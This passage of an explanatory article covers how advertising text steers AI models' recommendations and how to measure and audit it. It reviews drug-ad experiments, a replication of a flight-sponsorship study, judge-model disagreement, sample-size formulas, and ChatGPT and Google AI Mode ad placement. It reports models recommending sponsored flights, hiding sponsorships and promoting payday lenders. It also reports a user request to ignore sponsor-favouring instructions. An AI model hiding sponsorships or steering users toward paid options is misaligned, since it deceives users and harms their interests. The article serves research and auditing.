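Praise never led either model to choose a tool that did not cover the country or language in the request. But when a tool's stated numerical limit was too small for the job, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%. In one task that required handling a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool limited to 5 MB half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

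Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices on such tasks from 49% to 88%. Most of the gain came from removing the praise, since nano chose correctly 84% of the time when given ordinary sentences without praise.

These results are provisional because two independent raters had not finished checking whether any of the praise contained a factual claim, and the argument depends on that check. "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" is close to a statement of fact, so the superlatives are cleaner evidence. The combined praise still added 35 points with nano and 31 with mini on three types of task that Wang had kept back for a final test, but no single kind of praise had a clear effect after correction for multiple tests.

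### Testing claims and labels separately

Omar and colleagues did not test the same product information without the advertising label, so we don't know how much the information and the label each contributed to the 12.7-point shift.

A two-by-two test would separate the effect of the claims about a drug from the effect of the label. The tester writes four versions of each case: one with neither, one with the claims as plain text, one with only the label and the drug's name, and one with both. The label-only version resembles a "reminder" advertisement in the United States, which, according to StatPearls, names the drug but may not include its uses, benefits or adverse effects. Harvard Health's *Do not get sold on drug advertising* distinguishes reminders from "product claim" advertisements, which discuss a drug's benefits and risks.

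Suppose the models choose the promoted drug at these invented rates:

| | No label | Advertising label |
|---|---|---|
| No claims | 35% | 36% |
| Claims | 45% | 48% |

The claims add 10 points without the label and 12 with it. The label adds 1 point without the claims and 3 with them. The average effects are

claims: ((45 − 35) + (48 − 36)) / 2 = 11 points

label: ((36 − 35) + (48 − 45)) / 2 = 2 points

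With 200 independent answers for each version, the standard error of each average would be about 3.5 points. The effect of the claims would be clear, but the effect of the label could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,400 answers per version.

A result like this would show that most of the shift came from what the advertisement said about the drug, and that the same sentences in a leaflet not labelled "advertisement" would have had nearly the same effect. If the label had added 11 points and the claims 2, it would be much harder to argue that information about the drug caused the shift.

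The test would not show whether the drug deserved the extra 11 points. The claims might be false or irrelevant to the patient, or the other drugs might have equal but unmentioned strengths. A fifth version could give comparable facts about all four drugs. If the promoted drug's share fell back to about 35%, the claims would have worked because the model had no similar information about the other drugs. If it stayed near 45%, the facts would seem to favour that drug, at least as the model weighs them.

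A label can also lower a product's share. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated the effect of shopping-site tags separately from price, rating and position. In its August 2025 results with default instructions, a "Sponsored" tag cut a product's odds of being chosen by about 23%, while an "Overall Pick" tag multiplied them by nearly seven. In an earlier, exploratory experiment by Wang, a "Sponsored" label reduced choices of the tool with the sales-heavy description by 26 to 34 points in four of five models and had little effect in the fifth, DeepSeek-V3.

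If the models in the drug study discounted labelled text in this way, the claims alone would have moved them by more than 12.7 points. Agents often receive promotional text without any such warning. Pouryousef and colleagues checked advertisements in tool results for five kinds of disclosure, including a sponsored label, the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the item. They found none of the five in 42.2% of the advertisements.

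## Do the measurements hold when repeated, and in services people use?

A programming detail can change a measured rate more than an advertisement does. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the flight study from its published description and found that three details missing from that description each changed a result by tens of percentage points. By comparison, advertising changed recommendations in the drug study by 12.7 points.

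The team tested 12 models, 10 of them with open weights. The other two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, had also been in the original study. Each model gave 100 answers in each experiment, and a judge model read most of them to decide, for example, which flight the tested model had recommended.

### Three hidden errors

The first error was an output limit that was too low. One of the judges, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before it gives a verdict, and the team had limited its output to 64 tokens. It used them all on reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded the missing verdicts as "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations was measured at 4.7%, whereas the original results for GPT-3.5 had suggested about 65%. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens solved the problem.

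The second error occurred because some models returned their answers in a field normally reserved for reasoning. The team's program read only the usual field, so it stored an empty answer and never sent it to the judge. This made these models seem to bring up the sponsored flight less often than they actually did.

In the third case, the judge received the model's private reasoning along with the answer. The reasoning often repeated the heading "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge wrongly counted this as telling the customer about the sponsorship. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the figures the team was trying to match. In the final results, with the reasoning removed, the ten open models hid the sponsorship in 72% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

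All three errors made the models look better behaved than they were. Maier and colleagues found them only because their first results disagreed with published ones, and a team testing a new chatbot would have no published results to compare with. Maier and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the code they actually ran. Testers can also count missing and unclear labels separately, and read a few dozen answers alongside the judge's labels.

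### Three judges, three rates

After fixing the errors, the team had three judges label the same answers from the ten open models, 1,000 from each experiment. The first row of the table comes from the experiment in which the customer asks for a flight, and the other rows come from the one in which the customer has already chosen the unsponsored flight.

| What the judge looked for | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o-mini |
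|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight | 47% | 65% | 71% |
| Brought up the sponsored flight | 42% | 43% | 47% |
| Described it more favourably | 23% | 33% | 45% |
| Left out its price | 8% | 6% | 18% |
| Hid the sponsorship | 33% | 5% | 34% |

The rates differ by 24 points, even though the judge only has to identify which of two flights an answer recommends. Some answers probably describe both flights and lean toward one without clearly choosing it, so the judge has to decide whether that counts as a recommendation. The paper treats GPT-4o-mini as overcounting because GPT-4o, a larger model, gave a lower figure. That is a reasonable guess, but comparing models can't establish which is right. People would have to label a sample of the answers to check.

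For the second experiment, the team measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Every pair of judges had a kappa of at least 0.78 on whether the model brought up the sponsored flight, but GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b had a kappa of only 0.14 on whether it hid the sponsorship. That means they agreed on about 70% of answers, when they would have agreed on 65% by assigning the label at random at the rates in the table. A disclosure rate from a single judge model is therefore much less trustworthy than a count of which products an answer mentions.

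### Why a difference can be sturdier than a rate

Suppose a judge correctly flags a share s of the sponsored recommendations and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If the true rate is p, then

measured rate = f + (s − f) × p

If the judge makes the same errors in two conditions with true rates p₁ and p₀, then f cancels when the tester subtracts one measured rate from the other:

measured difference = (s − f) × (p₁ − p₀)

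For example, let s be 95% and f be 25%. A true rate of 40% then measures as 53%, and a true rate of 10% measures as 32%. Both measured rates are much too high. The difference between them has the right direction but is 21 points instead of 30. If the true difference is zero, the measured difference is also zero, apart from noise.

The calculation fails if the judge makes different errors in the two conditions. For example, an advertisement might lead a model to mention a brand in passing, and the judge might count that as a recommendation. People can check for this by labeling some answers from each condition without knowing which condition they came from. A tester can also avoid most of the problem by requiring the model to name one option from a list, as the drug study did.

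### What replicated

With GPT-4o as the judge, as in the original study, the rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Only three of the 12 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original study. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two studies tested mostly different models. A more lenient judge could also have raised the count of models above 50%, because several fell between 44% and 50%.

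The two models that appeared in both studies also scored lower in the second. GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight 61% of the time, compared with about 70% implied by the original analysis. For GPT-4o, the figures were 45% and 71%. With 100 answers, the standard error is about 5 points, so GPT-4o's drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that OpenAI changed the model between the studies, since the name GPT-4o covers several versions.

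The effect of the customer's wealth held up much better. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers more often than to poorer ones, a pattern that would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. Three of the models each showed a clear gap on their own, of 21 to 24 points.

The team also varied wealth and commission for GPT-3.5 and collected 100 answers for each combination. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight.

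| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

With GPT-3.5, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by 78 to 80 points. Raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 5 points, and not always upward, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the wealth effect appears between $500 and $5,000, the range in which the customer becomes able to afford the more expensive ticket. A model that only avoided unaffordable flights would show much of the same pattern.

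The paper puts more emphasis on a regression whose intercept, 0.81, is close to the original 0.86. But the rates in the table are better evidence, because the two regressions measure wealth differently and their intercepts aren't strictly comparable.

The payday loan result also held up when repeated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 answers, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The team counted these with a keyword search instead of a judge, which avoids disagreement between judges but also counts answers that mention payday loans only to warn against them. After reading 30 answers, the team estimated this overcount at below 2%. Thirty answers are too few to support that estimate, because even if none of them were miscounted, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. The rates would still be very high after a 10% correction.

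### Asking for a comparison table

In the original study, researchers tried to reduce steering by changing the system prompt. Maier and colleagues instead added a short request to the customer's message, something an ordinary user could do. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Customer's request | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
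| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

In the ten open models, the table request moved 465 of 1,000 paired answers away from the sponsored flight and 6 toward it. In GPT-4o, it cut the share of answers favoring the sponsored flight from 45% to zero, while a system prompt to serve only the customer cut that share to 26%.

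The table request nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations by all three judges' counts, but the size of the drop in percentage points depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, the rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, or by 46 points. With GPT-4o-mini, it fell from about 71% to 1.9%, or by 69 points. The judges' rates differed by 24 points on ordinary answers and by about 1 point on answers to the table request, so their errors evidently differed between the two conditions. The relative drop was more consistent, at about 97% or 98% with any of the judges.

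The paper's title slightly overstates the table's effect. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone reduced the open models' rate to 2.4%. When a customer asks for the lowest price, recommending the expensive flight is a wrong answer. Many choices have no such rule. A doctor can't ask for the cheapest antidepressant if side effects matter more, and a neutral table would help only if the model filled it in fairly. The team did not test a table without the price rule.

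### How many answers a test needs

Even with a perfect judge, a test can fail because it is too small. Suppose a tester wants to detect a rise in a promoted drug's share from 35% to 45%, with 80% power. This means that, if the rise is real, the test will find it in 80% of attempts. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

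where p₀ is 0.35 and p₁ is 0.45. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the power. The result is 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2475) / 0.01, or about 372 answers per condition. By the same formula, 100 answers per model, as in the repeated flight study, can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points between two models near 50%. Rankings of models with similar rates therefore mean little.

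Answers to the same medical case are not independent, because a model that names sertraline once for a patient will probably name it again. The within-case correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers to one case are no more alike than answers to different cases, and 1 if they are always identical. With m answers per case and a correlation of r, the tester has to multiply the number of answers by

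1 + (m − 1) × r

For 20 answers per case and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 6.7, so the test needs about 2,500 answers per condition, from 125 cases. Collecting more answers per case barely reduces the number of cases needed, since even unlimited answers would require about 112. With only five answers per case, the factor falls to 2.2, and the test needs far fewer answers, about 820, but from more cases, 164.

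Pairing can reduce these numbers because the model's existing preference in each case cancels out, leaving only variation in the advertisement's effect and some sampling noise. If the effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 31 cases with 20 answers in each condition would be enough. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the test needs about 84 cases.

This helps explain why some results in the drug study were so uncertain despite its 258,559 answers. Its main experiment had 13 cases, and more answers to those cases could not have shown how the models would respond to different patients.

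### Where chatbot advertisements appear now

Even a large and accurate laboratory test may not describe a real service. In most of the experiments, the promotion was part of the text the model read, but the companies that now sell chatbot advertising place it in different ways.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ad revenue in August was running at $1 billion a year. Ads may appear only for people on the Free and Go plans.

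OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. They appear below the response with a label and run on systems separate from the chat model. ChatGPT can't see an advertisement unless the user shares it. Advertisements are not eligible to appear near conversations about health or politics.

If this description is accurate, the drug study's main result does not apply to ChatGPT's own advertisements, because no advertising text enters the prompt. Similarly, Portfolio reports that Wu and colleagues accept that the hidden prices and sponsorships they measured in their flight study cannot yet occur in this form in ChatGPT's advertisements, which are separate from the text. They also tested the live service by hand, asking for a particular brand that was not a sponsor. The advertisement below the answer often showed a competitor, or an article that ranked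 the requested brand lower. These examples are not a representative sample, but they show that an advertiser can compete for a user's choice without changing the answer.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September 2026, which let people chat with a business's agent after clicking an advertisement. The business chooses the information that the agent relies on, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) reports that these chats are clearly labeled and kept separate from the original conversation. A user who opens one therefore has reason to expect the agent to favor the business's own products.

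Google puts advertising nearer to the answer. In AI Mode, its conversational search service, a user might ask for the best language apps for a trip and receive a list. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes a test in which an ad can appear on that list as a "Highlighted Answer", marked "Sponsored". The ad includes an explanation of the product written by Google's Gemini model, and Google calls this explanation independent. Special offers can also appear within the AI Mode response. An auditor has to count paid and unpaid entries separately and check whether a paid entry displaces an unpaid one.

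Washenko (2026) reported in October, in *Google brings AI Mode advertisements to more countries*, that Google was extending this advertising beyond its first markets. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* lists ten new countries, including India, Canada and Nigeria. In the United States, advertisements can now follow a user's later questions in the same conversation.

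Prescription drug advertisements seem to be absent from Google's AI Mode so far. *Pharma in Google AI Mode* (Larkin, 2026) describes 50,000 advertisement placements that the marketing firm Adthena collected in the United States in August. None came from a major drug maker or leading prescription brand, because Google's first test of healthcare advertising excluded advertisements with the text disclaimers required of drug makers. Adthena sells this kind of monitoring, so it benefits if the market looks important, but it doesn't obviously benefit from reporting that these advertisers are absent.

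### Advertisements that reach agents through tools

The tool servers that Pouryousef and colleagues studied in *Ads for Agents* are the closest real counterpart to the laboratory setup. The model reads any advertisement in a tool's reply, so keeping a chatbot's own advertisements below the answer doesn't prevent those in tool replies from reaching the model.

Fewer than 1% of the open servers showed evidence of advertising. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, partly because another 159,724 servers required a login. They also examined 122,656 tool packages that people install on their own computers, and found advertising in 52. The market could grow, since they identified 173 advertising networks aimed at agents and chat apps, but only ten servers' descriptions mentioned one.

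They then tested whether the advertisements depend on what the user asks. They queried 171 tools on two topics, using a plain version of each query and a version that suggested a purchase or a narrower interest, and repeated the whole set five times. To compare two replies, they divided the number of advertisements that appeared in both by the number that appeared in at least one, so a score of 1 means the same advertisements and 0 means none in common. Repeating the same query gave an average score of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered the score by 0.42, and changing only the purpose of the query lowered it by 0.40.

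Tools varied widely around the average. The topic made no difference to the advertisements in 45% of them, while 29% replaced nearly all their advertisements when the topic changed. A tester who tried one query per tool would therefore miss many of the advertisements that other users' agents receive. The tools did not adapt their disclosures to the query, so a tool that left out the sponsored label for a general question also left it out when the user wanted to buy something.

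The researchers suggest replaying the collected replies through real agents to find out how often a model passes on the advertisement or drops the label.

### Auditing a live service from outside

An auditor without inside access to ChatGPT or AI Mode can't remove an advertisement and ask the same question again, so they have to find a comparison that approximates that test.

An auditor could compare accounts with and without advertisements. ChatGPT's Free plan lets users turn advertisements off, so the auditor could open 40 new accounts, turn advertisements off in 20 chosen at random, and ask the same questions in all 40 at the same time. Choosing at random prevents other differences between the accounts from systematically favouring either group. A few pairs of accounts with identical settings would show how much answers vary even when the settings are the same. Web researchers have used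 this method for years. Pouryousef and colleagues cite a study by Aniko Hannak and colleagues that used an identical control account and found personalisation in 11.7% of Google results.

Turning advertisements off on the Free plan also lowers the message limit and removes some tools, such as deep research, so any difference in the answers might come from the missing tools. The Plus and Pro plans have no advertisements, but they differ from the Free plan in other features too. Temporary Chats in the same account also have no advertisements, but they don't use the user's saved memories, so the auditor would have to keep memory off in the ordinary chats as well.

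Message limits also make it hard to collect enough answers. Any effect in a service that keeps advertisements apart from its answers is likely to be small, and detecting a rise from 35% to 37% would take about 9,000 independent answers per group. Finding no difference between the groups would also not rule out a preference for advertisers that the model learned in training, because that preference would affect both groups' answers.

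An auditor can instead compare the same account's recommendations before and after a campaign, or before and after advertising begins in a country, with no change of plan or features. OpenAI has published some of the relevant dates, such as the August 2026 launch in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

The main danger is that something else changes at the same time. GPT-4o's rate in the flight test was 26 points lower in the repeat, with no campaign to explain it. New reviews may appear, and a company that starts advertising in ChatGPT may also advertise on television and the web, where the model can find the results by searching. A second country without advertisements helps remove changes that affect both:

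estimated effect = (change where advertising began) − (change where it did not)

Suppose a brand's share of recommendations rises from 30% to 39% in a country where advertising began and from 31% to 37% in a country where it did not. The estimated effect of advertising is 9 − 6, or 3 percentage points. This estimate assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the advertising. That assumption fails if the brand launched a new product in only one of the countries.

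The remaining comparison is between advertisers and similar companies that don't advertise. An auditor might pair two hotel chains with the same prices and ratings and check which one the chatbot recommends more. This requires only one account and no history. But even when prices and ratings match, companies that buy advertising tend to differ in other ways that affect recommendations, such as having larger marketing budgets or better websites.

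It is also hard to know which companies belong in each group. Google draws AI Mode advertisements from ordinary campaigns, and as Larkin points out, a company with an eligible campaign may never have an advertisement shown. The company itself may not know, because Google does not report AI Mode results separately. An auditor who counted every eligible company as an advertiser would include companies whose advertisements were never shown, and would probably underestimate any effect.

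When companies are grouped by the advertisements that appear, the answer itself may affect the grouping. According to Search Engine Journal, Google can choose an advertisement using both the question and the AI's response, so an answer that praises espresso machines may lead to an advertisement for one. Finding the same brand in the answer and the advertisement is therefore not evidence that payment influenced the answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* reports that, for users who connect their apps, the same personal data may shape both the answer and the advertisement. Using new accounts with no history or connected apps removes that link but makes the test less like ordinary use.

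### What access would help

Without the chatbot company's help, an auditor and a cooperating advertiser could test whether an ad campaign changes the chatbot's recommendations. The advertiser would toss a coin each week to decide whether to run its campaign, and the auditor would ask the same questions every day without knowing the result. Over enough weeks, the effects of model updates and news would tend to balance out between weeks with and without the campaign. The test would cover only one advertiser, and it could easily miss an effect that built up slowly or lasted after the campaign stopped.

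The chatbot company could run a much better test by withholding advertisements from a random share of requests while keeping the plan, tools and model version the same. An auditor would need a record of which advertisements were eligible, which ones appeared and which model version answered. With advertisers' names and campaign dates, the auditor could choose the promoted options in advance.

The most direct check on OpenAI's statement would be to inspect the complete text that the model received in a random sample of conversations. If the input contains no advertising text, advertising can't have changed that answer in the way the drug advertisements did. If it does, the auditor could remove the advertising text and run the same conversation again. Outsiders can already check where the advertisements appear, but they can't see from the screen what text went into the model. The only audit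 of live chatbot advertisements that Pouryousef and colleagues know of, by Emma Lurie and colleagues, found that ChatGPT shows them below the response and apart from its text.

An auditor could not tell from inspecting the input whether advertising had influenced the model's training. They would need to know whether the company used clicks, sales or advertising revenue to train the model or to choose between versions of it, and have access to the earlier versions to compare their recommendations.
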